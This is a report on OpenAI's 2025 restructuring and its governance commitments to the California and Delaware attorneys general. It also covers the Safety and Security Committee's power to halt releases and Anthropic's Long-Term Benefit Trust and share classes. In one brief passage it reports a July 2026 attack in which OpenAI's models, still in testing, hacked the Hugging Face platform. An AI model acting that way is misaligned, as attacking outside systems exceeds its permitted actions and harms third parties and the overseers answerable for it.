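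The plan's opponents agreed that it was unlawful but sought different remedies. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block it, value the nonprofit's assets properly and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, called the nonprofit "little more than a rubber stamp" and wanted it dissolved and its wealth put to charitable uses.

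The Not For Private Gain letter followed later in April. Fortune counted more than 30 experts behind it, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control, remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and give the board its own staff and budget.

### Could any price be enough?

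The coalition mainly argued that a fair price would not make the deal lawful. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and controlling a leading developer is an unusually direct way to do that. The board can delay a release or decide who gets access to the technology. It can also honour a promise in OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first and help it instead. The coalition argued that no sum would let the nonprofit buy comparable influence elsewhere. It also pointed out that OpenAI proposed to spend the proceeds on other causes, and compared this to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund good works.

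The coalition found some support in a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which a court halted a charitable trust's sale of its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court doubted that even a premium for control would make up for the loss. The case is an imperfect precedent for OpenAI because the trust existed to run a school, which cash could have funded, and much of the concern was about the company's home town.

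One good reply to the claim that no price could suffice is that control is worth little to a board that cannot use it. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overstates the case, since the board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But it had to reverse the decision within days, and a buyer who knew this would not pay much for the same powers.

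The other reply is that money can buy a different kind of influence. Obsolete imagined a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding safeguards on every advanced AI developer. A law could slow down rival developers, which one cautious company cannot do alone. If such a campaign had a good chance of succeeding, selling control to pay for it might serve OpenAI's purpose better than keeping control. But OpenAI did not propose this, so the coalition's objection may still hold against the plan of December 2024 even if it does not hold against every possible sale.

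### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its statement, quoted by Lawfare, said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. Jennings's office later said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The business would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the cap on investors' profits would end.

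Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers argued to Bonta in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that no conversion was taking place, so the health-care cases did not apply. They said the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and could block a sale or a change of mission. In their view, the nonprofit was exchanging one financial interest for another and giving up nothing that required compensation.

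OpenAI and the coalition disagreed more fundamentally about what the charitable assets were. OpenAI's lawyers said they were mainly the nonprofit's financial interests in the capped-profit company. The nonprofit had received those interests in 2019 in exchange for property it transferred to the new business, at a value based on an independent appraisal, and had never diverted them to private use. Under that definition, an attorney general only has to check that the nonprofit receives enough new shares for its old interests. The coalition argued that the nonprofit also had to protect its control, including the right to govern artificial general intelligence once it existed. An attorney general cannot determine whether losing part of that control is acceptable by valuing shares.

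OpenAI argued that a richer foundation that kept control would serve the mission better than a poor one. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that if it could not raise comparable sums, companies with no charitable mission might develop artificial general intelligence instead. With ordinary shares, OpenAI could attract the capital to keep up, and the nonprofit would have shares it could sell to fund its own programmes. Taylor made the same case in October, when he announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", technical work to protect society from AI's risks.

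The lawyers' argument is partly persuasive. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because OpenAI did not offer conventional, easily understood equity. Ordinary shares would solve that problem without removing the nonprofit's control, as the coalition had suspected in April. The economist Luigi Zingales, who signed the coalition's letter, argued that OpenAI did not need to remove the caps either, because a limit of 100 times an investor's money hardly discourages investment. Later investors had much lower caps, though.

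The argument about competition also depends on the assumption that humanity would be better off if OpenAI, rather than a rival, built the technology first. Not For Private Gain questioned this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. In the coalition's view, nonprofit control was OpenAI's strongest claim to be different, so weakening it to stay ahead made little sense.

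### The clearance of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and Bonta told Fortune that he would "not be in court opposing" the recapitalization. OpenAI completed it the same day. In return, the two officials had obtained commitments on safety, control and reporting.

A statement of no objection is weaker than a ruling that a transaction is lawful. No judge decided whether the recapitalization advanced OpenAI's charitable purpose, or whether the nonprofit received full value for what it gave up. Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her three aims, but in her announcement she did not estimate the profits that the nonprofit might have received above the old caps. Obsolete reported that legal experts had repeatedly said OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. Lovely concluded that the decision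 was more political than legal, since both attorneys general hold elected office and OpenAI had become important to the economy.

One of the concessions gives some support to that view. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside the protection of charitable assets and the priority of safety. Staying there benefits the state's jobs and tax revenue, and perhaps its attorney general's ability to supervise the company, but the location of OpenAI's offices matters little to humanity as a whole. Brody warns that a charity's assets do not belong to the government and that its founders, not the state, choose whom it serves.

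The attorneys general still changed the outcome. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the business's directors and gained a larger stake. The coalition mainly regretted that the nonprofit had less say in the business than before, except on safety and security. The nonprofit also lost its exclusive right to govern artificial general intelligence.

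### What the foundation received

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC when the recapitalization closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. At the time, investors valued the company at about $500 billion, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, Microsoft's about $135 billion, and everyone else's about $235 billion.

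The foundation also received a warrant, a contractual right to more shares later. It gets those shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price exceeds that mark. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published how many shares the foundation could receive.

Press reports and court fights have produced several other figures for the nonprofit's interest, and they measure different things.

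| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About $30 billion | January 2025 | Reported value of the nonprofit's proposed shares under the first plan, without control |
| $97.4 billion | February 2025 | Musk's bid for the nonprofit, including its control of OpenAI |
| About $130 billion | October 2025 | 26% of the shares, without the warrant or any value for control |
| About $167 billion | 31 December 2025, reported in December 2026 | Shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion |

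A $30 billion stake would have been between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on whether OpenAI is valued at the $340 billion at which it was raising money or the $157 billion of its previous round. At the October valuation of $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion. So if the report was right, the nonprofit's larger share accounts for between $34 billion and $86 billion of the increase to $130 billion, and the rise in OpenAI's valuation accounts for the rest.

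Musk's bid was more than three times the reported $30 billion. Some of the difference was presumably a premium for control, since the first plan would have taken control from the nonprofit without putting a price on it. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a "sham" by a competitor. The bid is weak evidence of what a willing buyer would have paid, because Musk owned a rival and his lawyers had said he would drop the offer if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. It still gave the attorneys general a reason to ask why the nonprofit should give up control for nothing. The bid became much less relevant once the nonprofit decided to keep control. It equaled 29% of the company's $340 billion valuation, not far from the 26% stake that the foundation received while keeping control.

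The $167 billion figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) excerpts the newspaper's report, which ranks the foundation as the largest American charity by estimated assets. Most of the increase from $130 billion comes from $26.8 billion in rights to shares, apparently the warrant, which OpenAI left out of its October figure. The shares themselves had gained about 8% in value.

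The foundation could spend very little of this. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year. A private foundation, the tax category for most endowed grant-makers, generally has to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* To pay for its $25 billion commitment, the foundation will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them.

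What the foundation gave up is the hardest thing to value. Under the old structure, it reportedly had only about 2% of the equity but was entitled to every dollar above the investors' caps. Suppose, hypothetically, that the caps allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total, and ignore the nonprofit's 2%. If OpenAI returned $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, compared with $130 billion from a 26% stake. At about $1.35 trillion, both arrangements would give it roughly $350 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from the stake plus whatever the warrant added.

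The foundation therefore gave up most of the gains from an extraordinary success for a much better return from an ordinary one. That could be a sensible trade for a charity that needs money soon, but OpenAI had introduced the caps for the extraordinary case, in which one company might capture a large part of the world's wealth. Altman said in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one developer might dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete took the effort to remove them as a sign that investors thought such a success possible. Because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps' terms, outsiders cannot tell whether 26% was a fair exchange.

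The new stake also changes the foundation's incentives. At the October price, a safety delay that cut OpenAI Group's value by 1% would reduce the foundation's wealth by $1.3 billion, more than 30 times what it gave away in 2025. Not For Private Gain raises a similar concern about the warrant, because its 15-year deadline rewards the foundation for fast growth even when the public would be safer if OpenAI slowed down.

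## What OpenAI promised California and Delaware in 2025

The foundation's stake gives it a financial reason to favour fast growth, so it matters a great deal who at OpenAI decides questions of safety. Bonta and Jennings obtained nearly identical promises on this before they allowed the recapitalization. Bonta's are in the California memorandum, a 28-paragraph agreement between his office and the nonprofit dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Jennings put hers in the Statement of No Objection she issued the next day.

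### Class N stock and the power to appoint

The foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC through a special class of shares called Class N stock. In paragraph 2 of the memorandum, OpenAI promised that only the foundation would appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds this stock. The foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain points out that the PBC's charter lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote, for up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Shareholders could therefore remove a director they thought too cautious, but the foundation would choose the replacement.

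The foundation's initial 26% stake makes even a two-thirds vote for removal difficult. If each share carries one vote, about 90% of the other shareholders' shares would have to be voted for removal to reach two-thirds without the foundation.

Paragraph 7 protects the foundation's control against changes by the PBC's own board. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
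- change the mission in its charter;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

The foundation could still give up control voluntarily, because paragraph 2 lets its board decide whether to relinquish the Class N stock. The directors would have to justify that decision under charity law. They would probably also have to tell Bonta's office first, since paragraph 19 requires notice of a change of control.

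### A duty to consider only the mission

Paragraph 8 replaces the usual balancing duty of a PBC's directors with a stricter rule for safety and security issues. On these issues, the PBC's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, and they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as the most important concession the attorneys general won.

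In the earlier example of a risky release, paragraph 8 would bar directors from counting the $1 billion in lost profit as a reason not to wait, though the PBC statute alone would allow it. They could vote for release only if they believed it would serve the mission better than waiting.

Money can still influence the decision indirectly. A director could accept OpenAI's argument that it must raise enough capital to keep up with its rivals, and so support a profitable release for the sake of the mission. An outsider would struggle to prove that profit was the real motive.

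Paragraph 8 also covers only "safety and security", and the usual balancing applies to everything else. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the PBC's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security". The term clearly covers a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much less clear whether it covers a chatbot that makes some users emotionally dependent, or OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed that contract.

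In paragraph 4, OpenAI agreed that the PBC would publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to pursue the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-conscious rival instead of competing with it. According to Not For Private Gain, this promise would legally bind the PBC only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done.

### The Safety and Security Committee

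OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors, including Altman, led it. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

The SSC oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. In paragraph 9, OpenAI promised to keep the committee in the foundation, where its members owe their duties to the mission. OpenAI also promised a contract between the foundation and the PBC that would give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and agreed to send Bonta's office a copy.

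Under paragraph 11, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The committee can therefore stop a release without showing that managers broke the company's rules.

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to be a foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe all the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same regular information as the PBC's directors. The memorandum does not bar the SSC's other members from the PBC's board. In August 2026, Inside Philanthropy identified D'Angelo, who is also a PBC director, as a member of the SSC.

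Outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends. Under paragraph 9, the right is "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, but the public never saw that practice, and OpenAI has not published the contract.

### Separate directors and regular reports

OpenAI promised in paragraph 14 that, within a year, at least one foundation director besides the SSC's chair would serve only on the foundation's board. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, but paragraph 15 lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies, even though several directors have personal investments or businesses with ties to OpenAI. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. The PBC's own chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

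Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Delaware's statute requires neither publication nor a yearly report. Paragraph 18 requires members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff to be available to do so every quarter.

The foundation must also give the office 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

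- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The 21 days do not begin until the notice contains all the material facts, and the foundation must pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires to review it. The period is one day longer than California's ordinary notice period for charities, but the requirement covers changes in control even if the charity sells no assets. The change does not need the attorney general's approval, and after the 21 days the foundation may go ahead unless a court stops it. But three weeks is long enough for the attorney general to prepare a lawsuit, and a change is usually much easier to block than to reverse.

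### What Delaware's statement adds

Bonta also obtained nearly all the promises in Jennings's statement. Not For Private Gain's list pairs the Delaware paragraphs with those in the California memorandum, and the clearest difference is that OpenAI promised only California that it would keep its headquarters there. The two officials' accounts of the Charter differ slightly. California's paragraph requires the PBC to publish it, while the Delaware Department of Justice describes the PBC as using its principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions".

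Delaware's statement matters more because it gives a second official a reason to watch OpenAI. Delaware law governs both the foundation and the PBC, so OpenAI would find it hard to dispute Attorney General Jennings's authority over the charity. If a future California attorney general lost interest in OpenAI, Delaware's could still act.

### A release that the committee opposes

Suppose the PBC's managers want to release a model that meets the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, but the SSC believes the tests missed a serious danger. Kolter could learn of the plan as an observer at the PBC's board meetings, and the committee could ask for more evidence. If its members were still not satisfied, they could order a halt to the release under paragraph 11. They would have to ignore any loss to the shareholders, including the foundation.

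The managers might argue that the dispute is about the product's quality, not its safety, so the committee has no say. Whether they were right would depend largely on the unpublished contract. If the contract supported the committee's position and the PBC released the model anyway, the foundation could sue the PBC for breach or replace its directors.

Either step would ordinarily need the support of the foundation's full board, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, and the other two could object but not outvote them. The nine would have to sue a company they help to run, or remove themselves from its board. They might instead side with the managers and narrow the SSC's authority. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice to the attorney general of any material change to that authority, but sets no minimum notice period.

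An attorney general could then sue the foundation's directors for putting the PBC's commercial interests ahead of the mission. But no paragraph requires OpenAI to tell the attorney general that the SSC has opposed a release. If the managers ignored the committee, Bonta's office might learn of it at the next quarterly meeting, after millions of people had used the model. In practice, a halt would depend on managers respecting the committee's decision or directors fearing a lawsuit.

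### What happens if OpenAI breaks a promise

The memorandum calls OpenAI's commitments "Representations" but introduces them with "It is therefore agreed". A representation is a statement the other side relies on. If OpenAI gave Bonta false information in 2025, he could argue that his agreement not to object no longer bound him, because paragraph 22 made it depend on that information. A promise of future conduct, such as the yearly report, is easier to enforce as a term of the agreement than as a representation.

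Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI consented to that court's jurisdiction. This removes much of the earlier doubt about whether a California court could hear a case about a Delaware charity's governance. The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone, but it lists no fine or other penalty for a breach.

If OpenAI missed a report or failed to appoint a director, a judge would most likely order it to comply. An attorney general might respond to serious deception by trying to undo the recapitalization, but that becomes less realistic as more people buy shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, and a judge would be reluctant to disturb investments that large.

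The only parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed it on the nonprofit's behalf. OpenAI Group PBC did not make the promises in its own name, so if it failed to publish a report, Bonta would probably have to pursue the foundation for not making its subsidiary comply. As non-parties, employees and members of the public probably cannot sue under the agreement.

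Bonta kept his other legal powers, which may prove more useful than the memorandum. In November 2026 he sued the foundation and the PBC over a July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not the memorandum.

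Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the agreements might still lead to closer supervision than before. The attorneys general could always investigate the nonprofit, but now they also have regular meetings and can check whether specific promises are kept. However, their authority over the business is narrower because the foundation controls less of it.

### The first year

Much of the public evidence on OpenAI's compliance comes from its critics. The *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, since it refers to the group's May 2026 letter to Bonta as its own. The Economic Security Project describes EyesOnOpenAI as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups that wants an independent charity to control OpenAI's nonprofit assets. The coalition therefore opposed the structure it was grading, and the report card opens with the claim that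 it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. The report card is a useful source of facts, though the grades it gives OpenAI are advocacy.

Not For Private Gain also opposed the restructuring, but its September 2026 review distinguishes more carefully between suspected and proven breaches. It rated OpenAI compliant on five of 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", including the promise that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. It did not find that OpenAI had clearly broken any of the 20.

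| Promise | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the PBC's directors | It still held the Class N stock in September 2026 |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board by late October 2026 | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| The PBC publishes a report at least yearly | It had published none by September 2026, with the first due soon afterwards |
| The PBC gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | The foundation has hired staff for grant-making, but none that are known to support the SSC |
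| The SSC can halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The foundation gives notice of changes to control or mission | No such change was known by September 2026 |

#### The overlapping boards

In October 2025 the foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also served on the PBC's board. OpenAI says it arranged this "to avoid fragmented governance" and make sure the mission and commercial success "advance together". The overlap makes some sense, because the 2023 board had little involvement in the business it controlled, and directors who know the PBC's plans can supervise it better. But it also means that the same people judge their own decisions. If the nine directors now on both boards are mainly loyal to the PBC, the foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors in effect lets them keep their own seats.

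OpenAI had said that an existing foundation director would leave the PBC's board within a year. Instead, it added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026, and then appointed Christiano to the foundation's board alone. The number of directors serving on both boards rose from seven to nine over the year, although their share of the foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%.

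Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires two foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's paragraph refers to "at least one current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. That would be a strict reading, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that OpenAI met the minimum requirement.

The report card suggests that OpenAI made the appointment for publicity, because it came about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over the July attack. But Christiano is well qualified to challenge the company. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the same problem. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the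 PBC's board. The foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". He will probably have more influence on the SSC than on the full board, where he has one of eleven votes.

#### The mission's wording

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. OpenAI's earlier tax filings referred to AI that "safely" benefits humanity. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the filing for 2024 cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that without an explicit reference to safety in either mission, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

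The change matters less than it appears. In paragraph 3 of the memorandum, OpenAI promised to keep the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the summary in a tax filing does not amend. Paragraph 8 gives directors a separate duty on safety, and Jennings's office described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. OpenAI would struggle to argue in court that safety was no part of its purpose. Ebrahim's concern is stronger for decisions outside paragraph 8, where an explicit mention of safety in the mission would have helped an attorney general.

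#### The committee's staff

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the SSC oversee the PBC. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to run its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive in September. The SSC's members are part-time directors who have to assess the work of one of the world's largest AI developers. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the PBC was "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

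The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates what the memorandum requires when it claims that the foundation must staff the SSC properly. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The board could therefore demand researchers for the SSC at any time. If it has not done so, the likely cause is its own reluctance rather than a gap in the agreement. PBC employees may also be helping the committee without public notice, but they would be helping to check their own employer.

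#### The committee's use of its veto

The best evidence that the SSC has influence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and said the committee's questions had delayed other releases too. He reported no resistance from the company. Nobody has said publicly which models these were, how long the delays lasted or whether the requests came before or after the memorandum. There is also no public record of the SSC ordering a halt, and a company that accepts a short delay might still resist a halt that cost it billions of dollars.

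A power to stop releases would not have prevented the July attack, because the models involved were still in testing. The SSC's wider authority over model development might have, if the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

### Selling shares without giving up control

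The Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the foundation's financial stake. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to EyesOnOpenAI, point out that the foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still control the PBC's board.

Such a sale would have an advantage for safety, because once the foundation held cash or other investments instead of shares, a delayed release would no longer reduce its wealth, apart from the value of its warrant. But the sale would also make it easier for shareholders to remove directors. They would need two-thirds of all the votes, rather than about 90% of the votes outside the foundation. The foundation would still choose the replacements, but a director who had seen colleagues dismissed over a costly delay might hesitate to support another delay.

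Issuing new shares can weaken the foundation's protection in the same way. Not For Private Gain estimates that the foundation's stake would have fallen to 22.3% after the March 2026 fundraising if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount. At that level, about 86% of the other shareholders' votes would be enough to remove a director.

OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Estrada's *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reports that Altman said in September the company would not rush. By 1 December OpenAI had moved the expected offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was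 meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, having lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

An offering would not necessarily end the foundation's control. If OpenAI sold only shares that carried no vote on appointing directors, the Class N stock would work as before, and the sale alone would not require 21 days' notice to Bonta. If investors insisted on such a vote, the foundation would have to approve the new shares under paragraph 7, and it would have to notify Bonta before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the offering.

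Aguilar and Bracy have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share sales, to pause the offering or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. They are mainly concerned that investors may not realise how much a charity could reduce their returns. The same disclosures could help the public, because to explain the risk properly, OpenAI would have to describe what counts as a safety and security decision and when the SSC can overrule the business.

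Public trading would also make the financial cost of halting a model visible, because the shares could fall within minutes of news that the SSC had done so. Investors might then sue the directors for the loss. Paragraph 8 would give the directors a strong defence, since the charter would have forbidden them to consider shareholders' financial interests in making that decision.

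## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, before OpenAI. It now has ordinary investors as well as the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to protect its mission. No charity controls the company. The trustees elect four of its seven directors and influence it mainly through them, but have no claim on its profits.

Anthropic explained in 2023 that directors of a public benefit corporation have strong reasons to put shareholders' financial interests first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. It thought this was especially dangerous in AI, where a company's decisions could greatly harm or help people who never dealt with it. It therefore wanted a shareholder with no financial stake in the share price.

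### How the trust works

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with seats for five trustees. Its purpose matches the company's and includes shareholders' returns, so a trustee who cared only about safety would misunderstand the role, as would a director of a public benefit corporation. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee. Morley and colleagues explain that this trustee's narrow duties keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts.

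The trustees hold Class T stock, a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove certain directors. An early version of the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, and Anthropic created the Class T stock two years later. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. One milestone was $6 billion in total funds, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic promised the trustees a majority within four years regardless of fundraising, and said the gradual start would let it correct an experimental design. The board has since grown to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trustees' right to elect four directors to February 2026.

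Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain steps that could greatly change its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto such a step, so if they objected, they would have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elect.

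The trustees can ask for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse a request, for example to protect confidential customer information or because the effort would be clearly unreasonable. The trustees need this help because the Class T stock pays them no money they could use to hire their own experts.

### The trustees and the directors they have chosen

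Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees, and Zinner reports that they must also give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, sits on that committee, which hears about the trustees' appointments. Stock exchange rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt from this requirement.

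By October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the first five trustees still serving;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July;
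- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, who joined in October.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, though Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees. Paul Christiano, who did make his career in the field, was one of the first five trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

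That would matter less if the trustees chose directors with the missing expertise. In October, their three appointees on the board were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Both have experience running large organisations, and Narasimhan knows an industry that must test its products for safety, but neither is a specialist in the dangers of advanced AI.

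The trustees' independence also has limits. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to join the company has a reason not to upset its executives, even if barred from holding its shares.

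The trustees have been slow to use their main power. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 filled the last of their four seats. Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned from another of those seats in May, and loops found it still empty on 7 October. For more than four months, then, the trustees did not use their right to choose a majority of the board, which had three directors chosen by them and three elected by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

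### Shares and votes after the offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the federal securities regulator in October before the company sold shares, describes five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public could buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
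|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

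Anthropic's Class N stock is unrelated to OpenAI's stock of the same name, which gives the OpenAI Foundation its power to appoint directors.

The founders needed a special share because they owned too little of the company to control it through ordinary shares. Dario Amodei held only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the new arrangement. Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own, now holds the single Class F share.

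That share keeps its 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues. If a majority of the continuing founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

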